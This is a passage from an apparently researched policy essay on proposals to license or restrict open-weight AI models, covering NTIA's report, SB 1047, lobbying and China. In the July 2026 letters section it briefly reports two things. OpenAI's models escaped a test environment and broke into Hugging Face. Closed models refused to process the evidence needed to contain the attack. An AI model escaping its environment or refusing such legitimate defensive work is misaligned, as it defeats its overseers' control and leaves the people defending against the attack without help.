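President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a report on open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments in February 2024 and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 30 July. *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the agency reached its conclusion through a marginal risk analysis.

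NTIA considered three policies for the government: restricting the availability of weights, continuing to evaluate open models while building the government's capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose evaluation and advised against restricting weights "at this time".

Those last words allowed for a licence later. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act on it, possibly by restricting access to models. The condition was loose, because monitoring would only have to indicate that limits on future models might be appropriate. Officials were also to prepare policy responses to particular risk scenarios, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

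NTIA acknowledged that its report offered relatively little insight into future releases. It thought that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits of future models would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of their capabilities. It also acknowledged that the federal government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. The case for waiting therefore depended on a monitoring system that the government still had to build.

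NTIA could recommend a monitoring system but could not fund it or order other agencies to take part. Less than six months after NTIA's report, President Trump rescinded the order that had commissioned it. The voluntary early access under Executive Order 14409 provides some monitoring, but the testing framework is secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials compare open models with any baseline, or whether the results would ever lead them to ask for restrictions.

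The NTIA report is good evidence that doubts about marginal risk affected policy, because the agency considered restrictions and rejected them, but it doesn't show that those doubts prevented a licensing regime. NTIA's advice came ten months after the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, so it cannot explain why the senators had not produced a licensing bill by the end of 2023. Even if the agency had recommended licensing, Congress would still have had to pass a law. The advice also didn't stop Romney and his colleagues from introducing S. 5616 less than five months later.

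### How far open models lag behind

One part of the comparison, how far open models trail closed ones in capability, is fairly easy to measure. If the gap is large, supporters of licensing can argue that there is still time to act before dangerous abilities become available to everyone, while opponents can argue that a new open model adds little if the two are nearly equal.

Artificial Analysis combines the results of many tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. On 17 July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 57, about three points behind Claude Fable 5, the best closed model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month earlier, the best open models had been 16 points behind Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3's launch alarmed American politicians and companies, though Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) included a warning that early tests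 might overstate how reliably the model did real work.

The gap looked wider again by the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Index version | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Before 4.1 | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro: 54 | 6 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3: 44 | 16 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 (weights followed on 27 July) | 3 |
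| September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: 44 | 9 |
| 27 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 (weights followed on 4 November) | 12 |

In November the closed models moved further ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than its predecessor, which puts it at about 62, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher still, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That put the closed models at least 16 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro's October score.

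Much of the movement in the table comes from changes to the index. The same Kimi K2.6 model scored 54 in April and 43 in June because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests with harder ones. Keeping the same tests forever would not solve the problem. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls that a mistake because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

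Time is a better measure of how far open models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model had first reached each open model's score on a separate Artificial Analysis scale designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached 337 only 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model.

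The lag shows no obvious trend over a longer period. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, was 71 days behind on release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in December 2026, was 175 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, which has its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so open models are probably further behind the best existing models than these figures suggest.

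A model's overall score is a poor guide to any particular danger. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among all models, open or closed, on a test of multi-step computer tasks, which include software engineering. Artificial Analysis reported that it scored 34 percent on a test of scientific research tasks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63. Amazon (2026) found much the same pattern when it compared Ergo with its rivals. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat both leading closed models at software engineering but scored only about half as high as GPT-6 Astra on the scientific tasks.

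Judging by these tests, open models may have caught up in the skills that matter for hacking while remaining well behind in those that matter for biology. This is a guess about misuse, because none of the tests measures how much a model helps a novice do harm. Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. On tasks that Amazon took from its own businesses and kept out of training, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 59 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85 percent. Amazon was promoting a competing open model, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lead of the closed ones.

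Even a perfect measurement of the gap between open and closed models would not settle the argument about marginal risk, because a capability index doesn't measure safeguards. Opponents of licensing will say that an open model three months behind the best closed models adds little to what people can already do with the closed ones. Supporters will answer that customers of closed models face safeguards and supervision, which a downloaded copy lacks. In the invented example, the two sides disagree about whether closed models allow 16 successes or 36, which depends on how well the safeguards hold.

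Comparing a release with earlier open models avoids this dispute, and by that measure a single release can make a large difference. In late October the best models with published weights scored 32 on the index, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had scored 46, raising the top score among open models by 14 points.

### Who has to prove it

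Supporters of licensing object that the marginal risk test requires the regulator to prove its case with evidence that may arrive only after the harm. Kapoor and colleagues do want governments to fund independent research first, and to consider further intervention once the uncertainty has fallen and the marginal risk has turned out to be significant. Their example of an intervention is to strengthen the likely targets of an attack, not to restrict models. Waiting for evidence makes sense for spam, because a government that acts a year late has lost little, but it makes much less sense for a pandemic.

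The usual reply is that if the state could ban anything that might help a criminal, without asking how much help it adds, nobody could safely publish ordinary tools. Photoshop can produce fake sexual images. Metasploit, a free program for testing network security, is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Wikipedia describes dangerous pathogens.

This is a good argument against banning everything that might contribute to harm, but not against a law that requires the developer to make the comparison. Drug companies already work under such a rule. They have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, often by comparing patients who take it with patients who take a placebo or an existing treatment. Marcus's proposal to the Senate also put the burden of proof on the developer.

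NTIA thought that measuring marginal risk was close to impossible, so the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove the danger and can't, the developer publishes the model, but if the developer must prove that the danger is small and can't, even a harmless model stays private. Large companies could at least pay for trials with hundreds of novices. A university or a start-up probably couldn't, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against compliance costs that open developers would struggle to bear. The fear of a near-ban is therefore reasonable even under a law based on marginal risk, if developers must prove that the risk is small.

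A regulator could base the decision on probabilities instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that delaying a model by three months costs $500 million in lost research and business, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and that the delay would halve the expected loss because others would use the time to prepare. The delay would then be worthwhile if the release had more than a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A record of past harms could not establish a chance that small, and tests could not rule it out. The regulator would have to rely on expert judgement, and an official who took the most pessimistic expert seriously could justify holding back almost any capable model.

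Still, the objection overlooks that researchers could gather evidence before anyone is harmed. They could test the best closed model with its safeguards switched off and learn roughly what open models will be able to do about three months later. They would need the developer's cooperation, and they would have to be quick, because a serious laboratory trial can easily take longer than three months. A 90-day review like the one in S. 5616 would roughly double the time available, at least for models whose developers obeyed it.

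Testing in advance works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't cover risks that nobody knows anything about beforehand. A licensing official would have the same difficulty. The official could only hold the weights back while the developer offered the model as a hosted service, and hope that users ran into the problem while the developer could still switch the model off.

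## Opposition from companies, start-ups and researchers

A licence to publish weights would hold up open developers but not closed ones, which could go on selling access. Opponents of licensing rest their main argument on differences like this one:

1. Permission costs money and time, and much of the cost is the same for a small developer as for a large one.
2. The cost therefore takes a bigger share of a small developer's budget.
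3. Some small developers give up, and large firms gain their customers.
4. Large firms foresee this, which is why they ask for licences.

This is a version of the worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. It combines a prediction that licensing would entrench large firms with an accusation that those firms support it out of self-interest. The prediction could be right even if no large firm wanted licensing, and a self-interested company may still be right that the public needs the rule it asks for.

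### Who would pay

Critics made both points soon after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. Vice's *OpenAI tells Congress the US should create AI licenses* treated the proposal as a familiar lobbying move, in which dominant companies suggest rules that make it harder for competitors to enter. In Mammoth Times' *Should AI development require a license*, Hedger, a critic of occupational licensing, argued that even if Altman meant well, companies of IBM's size could comply with a licensing regime and would take advantage of it. Altman answered by pointing to the capability threshold he had proposed.

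A training-budget threshold removes much of the disproportionate cost to smaller developers. If a government review cost $2 million, it would equal 40 percent of a $5 million training budget but 2 percent of a $100 million one. A rule that started at $100 million would exempt the smaller developer.

Most start-ups download and adapt large models published by richer companies instead of training their own. If a licensing requirement led Meta to keep its next model private, those start-ups couldn't build on it, even if they didn't need a licence themselves. Exempting models below a threshold wouldn't solve this, because the models they would lose are above it.

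It is hard to say how much they would lose. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) cites research that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70 percent and saved consumers $25 billion. Ramaswamy and Perault both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. The estimate also covers all open models, while a licence would affect only the most capable and would delay some of those rather than stop them.

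### What the closed-model companies asked for

If the closed-model companies wanted licences in order to shut out competitors, one would expect them to keep asking. Most of them didn't.

In 2023 both OpenAI and Microsoft called for licensing. Nine days after Altman's testimony, Microsoft published a blueprint, *Governing AI*, that proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them.

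By May 2025 both companies' public statements had changed. Altman told senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press, and he doubted that the industry needed federal technical standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also urged a hands-off approach at the same hearing. Anthropic supported more regulation than they did, but only transparency requirements. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested exempting smaller developers by setting a cutoff of around $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

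OpenAI changed its position again in June 2026, when it published a blueprint for a federal law. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would require a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. OpenAI was therefore asking for a compulsory test, not a licence. Khan still called the evaluation and audit requirements a "tollbooth" for any start-up trying to enter the frontier tier, and noted that the blueprint did not set a threshold or settle who would pay. In September, Altman described the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model as a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

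Anthropic went further eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release that failed safety tests. He explained that Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency because nobody could yet see what form the dangers would take, and a law written too early might have missed them. Anthropic's detailed proposal (2026) offers legislators several designs. In one, which is closer to a stop order than to a licence, an agency could fine a developer or forbid its next models if reports were missing or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe.

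Anthropic's rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An Anthropic lobbyist told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting that threshold, but WIRED's reporter thought several might, because competitive models now cost billions. A company below both financial thresholds would be exempt even if it trained a dangerous model, and if it published the weights, nobody could fix that gap afterward.

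David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

OpenAI's record suggests that it favoured regulation while no bill was close, resisted it once legislators began drafting, and later backed a federal law that would override the states, rather than following a steady plan to use licences to keep out competitors. Khan found that the blueprint specified this override far more fully than the tests that were supposed to replace state law. Anthropic sells only closed models and would gain if open competitors had to wait, yet its proposals would bind Anthropic itself from the first day, so its motives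 can't be settled from this record. In 2024, OpenAI and Google fought a California rule much weaker than licensing, although proponents of the capture argument describe them as the sponsors of licensing.

### Researchers and openness in 2023

Opposition to restrictions on open models began when licences were first proposed. The record of Altman's first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), includes a letter from Stability AI, which is known for its open image generator.

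Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The more than 70 initial signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford. Well over a thousand more people signed later. The statement conceded that people could abuse open models, but said that the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny tends to make technology safer. It also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power. Meanwhile, France and its start-up Mistral were making a similar case to the negotiators of the EU's AI law.

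Senator Blumenthal had hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. Organised opposition existed before then, so it could have discouraged him. But the Mozilla statement didn't mention his plan or name licensing as its target, and it came seven weeks after he and Hawley had published their framework. The statement is evidence that a legislator looking for expert support in late 2023 would have found the experts split, but not that the split stopped a bill.

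### California's SB 1047

The best-documented fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024. The version that passed in August, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), would have required developers to write and publish a safety plan before training a very large model, secure the weights against theft and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would not have needed a licence or any other permission to release a model. They would have judged for themselves whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state's Attorney General could have sued them if they judged wrongly.

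The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Three of its requirements alarmed people who publish or use open models.

**Certification.** Early versions of the California bill required developers to certify their compliance each year, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency called the Frontier Model Division. Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, promoted the idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explained that this was wrong, because perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false. The clause was still uncomfortable for open developers, who would be swearing to the safety of models that other people could then alter.

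A developer had to be able to shut its model down promptly, which it cannot do to a copy on someone else's computer. The final text required this only where the developer controlled the model. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, still argued in an August 2024 Fortune column that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might disappear.

The bill had to assign responsibility for published models that other people fine-tuned. In the final version, a person who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties, but the original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent modified copies from posing unreasonable risks. Read literally, the definition of those copies excludes any that cost less than $10 million to fine-tune. This looks like a drafting error, since people usually remove a model's refusals through cheap fine-tuning.

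SB 1047's duty of care was the most serious difficulty for open weights. A company that publishes weights has to take nearly all its precautions beforehand, and if its tests showed that a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning would make the model dangerous, reasonable care might mean not publishing at all. The bill could therefore have kept a dangerous open model private while letting a closed model with the same abilities go on sale, though supporters would say that was its purpose. Ramaswamy and Perault overstate the difficulty when they write that the bill required control over downstream uses.

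The bill also protected developers by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms that the developer's model had not materially enabled. This is a rough version of the marginal risk test, applied by a court after release rather than by an official beforehand.

### The campaign over the bill

In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, told legislators that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". Andreessen Horowitz campaigned even harder than Y Combinator. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill. The California State Assembly's analysis listed the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the opponents. LeCun and Ng spoke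 out against it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, and eight other California Democrats in Congress.

Some of these people had mixed interests. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, had invested in Li's start-up, World Labs. Readers of her column would have wanted to know about the investment, though it doesn't refute her argument that academic research depends on models scientists can inspect and rerun.

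Supporters of SB 1047 included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Elon Musk gave it cautious support. In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked the governor to sign the bill, though several of those companies opposed it.

Polls from the two sides disagreed about public support for SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found in late August that 70 percent of Californians supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in support and 46 percent against. Few respondents can have known much about the bill, so the gap mostly reflects how each pollster described it.

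The campaign clearly changed the text. On 15 August Wiener accepted a long list of amendments, which Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, set out for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors:

- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing state agency took over its main tasks.
- The penalty of perjury went, and a statement to the Attorney General replaced the certification.
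- The state could seek civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.
- The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning became permanent, so no agency could lower it.

Calvin credits talks with industry, academics and open-source developers for the changes. Because a sponsor has little reason to exaggerate its opponents' influence, this is better evidence than anything the opponents wrote about themselves. The loss of the Frontier Model Division may have mattered most for licensing. A specialised agency that received certifications every year could have become a licensing office with one more amendment, while the Attorney General's staff, who bring lawsuits, were much less likely to take on that role.

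The amendments won over one company, Anthropic, which wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", as The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill* reported. Meta, Google and OpenAI stayed opposed. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

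### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using the model for something risky. Newsom wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, but he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought the state might well have to act alone.

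In his veto message, Newsom boasted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. He didn't mention open-source or open-weight models, or say that the bill would entrench large firms. Twelve days earlier, at a conference in San Francisco, he had spoken more directly about the bill's possible chilling effect on the open-source community. He therefore knew of the opponents' argument but left it out of his official reasons.

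The governor's official reasons for the veto are hard to reconcile. He said small models may be as dangerous as large ones, but that is a reason for a wider law, which Meta and Y Combinator would have liked even less. Senator Wiener's office complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked the governor and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

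The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house. The Senate's 30 votes for the bill were enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short, and neither house tried. Ramaswamy and Perault attribute the failure of SB 1047, and of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, partly to concern about the effects on competition and research. That is plausible for SB 1047, but they offer no evidence that it was true of the framework.

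### SB 53, a year later

After the veto, Newsom announced he was working with Li and other researchers on a better approach. The group's report came out in June 2025 and recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and outside checks on companies' claims. Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
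|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations and over $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 training operations, with most duties only for developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Release | Forbidden if the developer's model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the developer has published a report on the model |
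| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report to the Attorney General | Report to the state's emergency office |

SB 53 imposes transparency duties but barely restricts open weights. The two bills had the same author and went to the same governor, but only the one without a rule about release became law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same pattern across American states through June 2026, with the strictest bills failing and modest ones that resembled what companies already did becoming law.

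Comparing two bills can't isolate the cause. By 2025 Newsom also had a report from his own advisers to rely on, and a second veto would have been awkward after he had promised to act. But if SB 1047 was too strict for California in 2024, a licensing law would have been too, because it would have been stricter. Newsom's objection to regulating by computing power would have applied more strongly to a law that made developers above a computing threshold ask permission.

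### The letters of July 2026

There was no serious American attempt to restrict open models for two years after SB 1047, until federal officials threatened to act against Chinese models in July 2026, following the launch of Kimi K3. On 22 July nearly 200 venture-funded companies, organised as the Little Tech Association, asked President Trump not to cut off American access to Chinese open weights. These companies, which depend on other people's models, now made the capture argument too. According to ComplexDiscovery, they argued that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few dominant American suppliers.

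The larger letter, which Jensen Huang shared, followed on 24 July. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces it with the later list of signatories. The letter first had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. The number roughly doubled within a day, when OpenAI and Google joined, and reached 77 by 28 July and about 270 in August. The August list included Amazon, which had been conspicuously absent at first, but not Anthropic.

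Besides opposing early restrictions, the signatories asked the US government to pay for more computing power for start-ups and researchers and to address unlawful distillation through narrow laws. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed systems creates a few points of failure. They could point to an incident earlier that month, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence.

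Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and venture firms fund companies that would rather not pay frontier prices. It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google signed, since they mostly sell closed models. Perhaps they wanted to avoid looking like the beneficiaries of a ban. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that the two companies had left Anthropic alone to defend a business model all three relied on.

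Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access would always favour defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building a defence would take years. He wanted compulsory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and thought that the tests would eventually have to include China.

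The letter opposed prohibition and Amodei didn't want it either, so much of the quarrel was about a policy that neither side supported. The two sides disagreed about what should happen after a bad test result. OpenAI could sign the letter and still support compulsory evaluation because its version gave the evaluator no power to stop a release, whereas Anthropic wanted somebody to have that power.

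A test that treats open and closed models alike may also affect them differently. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would judge the risk of a model as deployed, taking account of active safeguards. A closed model whose developer blocks dangerous requests could pass, while an open model with the same abilities could fail because users can remove the blocks. This difference in risk is real, and an evaluator who ignored it would not be testing what people can do with the model, though open developers may see a rule that happens to suit Anthropic. Amodei hoped that new ways of training might narrow this difference in risk, and pointed to research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio.

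Not everyone at these companies shared their employer's position. On 28 July Anthropic joined more than 1,100 AI employees, some from companies that had signed the open-weights letter, in a petition asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying reports give limited evidence of the opponents' influence because they don't show how much companies spent to protect open weights. Companies that lobby in California must disclose which bills they worked on and their total spending each quarter, but they don't have to break that spending down by bill. Federal reports have the same gap. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but it also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's safety.

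These records are better evidence of who had access to lawmakers and when. On SB 1047, the public record shows that opponents objected to particular clauses and that Wiener then removed or softened several of them. It is harder to attribute the veto to lobbying. Newsom heard from the opponents, but he also heard from Hinton, Bengio and employees of the companies concerned, and California's large stake in the AI industry could have influenced him without any lobbying. The same campaign had failed to stop the bill in either house. Showing that lobbying caused the veto would require evidence that he had been ready to sign, and none is public.

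Campaign groups raised much larger sums before the midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Meta set up its own groups for state races. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. One of Leading the Future's early targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a transparency law. Legislators who sponsored a licensing bill would presumably have risked even stronger opposition.

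This money can't explain why the 2023 and 2024 proposals failed, because the groups didn't exist yet. It may have affected what legislators were willing to propose afterwards, but that is hard to verify, because a member of Congress who quietly drops a licensing bill for fear of a hostile advertising campaign leaves no vote or veto to examine.

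## Competition with China and the problem of enforcement

Opponents of licensing also had an argument for people who cared little about start-ups or open science. If the United States held back its own open-weight models, they said, people would simply use Chinese ones. As a case against a national licence, the argument has four premises:

1. The licence binds only developers within the country's reach.
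2. Foreign developers go on publishing comparable weights.
3. Users switch to those weights.
4. The switch does the country more harm than the licence prevents.

The argument about competition with China is also about enforcement, because a government that could keep foreign weights out of its market would have much less to fear from users switching to them.

### DeepSeek R1 turns the argument round

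Before 2025, rivalry with China was often a reason to restrict open weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models for intelligence work. Readers could conclude from the report that American companies were giving useful technology to a rival.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model of that kind, and anyone could use it under the permissive MIT licence. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Because R1's weights were already public, keeping American weights private would not stop others from getting these abilities.

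Senator Hawley responded within days by introducing the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act on 29 January. The bill would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, exports of American AI technology to China, and joint research. Read literally, it would have made downloading R1 an illegal import, and press reports noted that wilful violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill went to committee and has not become law.

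Hawley wanted to restrict both American and Chinese developers, which is evidence against the view that fear of China turned Congress against regulating American ones. He had co-written the 2023 licensing framework, and eight months after proposing his import ban he proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced models. If both bills had passed, American companies would have had to submit to tests, and their customers could not legally have switched to Chinese models.

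R1 also appeared too late to explain the earlier failures. Senator Romney's bill, for example, had lapsed about two weeks before.

### Whom a licence can reach

A law on model releases can formally cover foreign developers, as Romney's bill would have. A foreign company with American customers has a reason to comply. But a company that only posts model files, and has no staff or money in the United States, can ignore a fine.

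The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how much easier it is to control a domestic company with a hosted model. The department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. As Khawam recounts, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A similar order could not have switched off Kimi K3, because Moonshot does not control the copies.

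Officials have also considered the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods and technology without a licence. Listing a Chinese developer can make it harder for the company to buy chips, which may slow its next model, but it does not forbid Americans to download the developer's weights. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is already on the list. Yet NIST, the government's standards institute, identified a Zhipu model as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities so far, according to a joint report of 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China.

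### Whether foreign weights stay available

Published weights stay available, but Chinese companies may not keep publishing their best models. The committees found that leading Chinese developers were losing a lot of money and relied on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Moonshot's copyright terms already restrict some large commercial users, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If China also required permission to publish models, American users would have fewer new ones to switch to.

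The quality of future Chinese models may also depend on American companies. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from abilities extracted from American models through distillation, and that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect those models' outputs. If that is right, closed-model companies could widen the gap between American and Chinese models by stopping distillation.

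Anthropic tried to make its models' reasoning harder to extract in October 2026. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes measures including a detector for bulk extraction, limits on suspicious accounts and a change that stops users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning. Anthropic said these steps had cut extractable reasoning by 90 to 99 percent. That figure covers only Anthropic's own service, and a Chinese developer could turn to a less protected American one. The effect on Chinese models will become clear only when the next few appear.

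The premise about foreign supply was therefore sound in 2026, but it depended on decisions in Beijing and San Francisco that could change within a year. It was much weaker in 2023, when the best open models were American.

### How copies spread, and who can stop them

A developer usually starts by uploading the weights to Hugging Face, or to a Chinese site such as ModelScope. Other people download them and post their own versions. Some fine-tune the model for a particular task, while others quantise it, storing each number less precisely to make the file smaller. Cloud companies add the model to their catalogues, and software firms build it into products under a different name, so customers may not know which model they are using.

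A government can impose duties at several points in a model's distribution. For example, it can order a hosting site to delete a model's page and refuse new uploads. The site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned or quantised copy would get through. To catch those copies, the site would have to compare the weights or require uploaders to declare which model they started from, which some would lie about.

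Cloud providers offer two services that call for different rules. In one, the provider runs the model and sells its output, so it can remove a forbidden model from its catalogue within hours. In the other, customers rent a machine and install any software they choose. The provider does not normally inspect what they run, but a law could require it to identify customers and close an account when officials report a forbidden model.

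Control over rented machines matters most for the largest models. A user needs about 20 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold Kimi K3's files. Compressing the model by storing its numbers in fewer bits would not help much, because Moonshot already uses only about four and a half bits for each. Few criminals own such equipment, but states do, and companies in many countries own it and would rent it out. Smaller models run on a laptop, where no cloud provider can intervene.

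Corporate buyers are the easiest to control. A company such as Airbnb has a legal department, assets and a reputation, and it will probably obey a rule even when nobody is checking. The state can require it to list the models in its products and to make its suppliers do the same.

Congress has used intermediaries in this way before. In April 2024 it passed a law that forbade app stores and hosting companies to distribute TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app two days later. President Trump then told officials not to enforce the law, and the companies restored TikTok in February. Unlike TikTok, a downloaded model does not depend on central servers.

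A president acting without Congress might lack the authority to block imports of model weights. The main statute on economic emergencies does not let the president block imports of informational materials, and courts relied on this exception in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody has established whether model weights count as informational materials.

### MacCarthy's ban and the users it would miss

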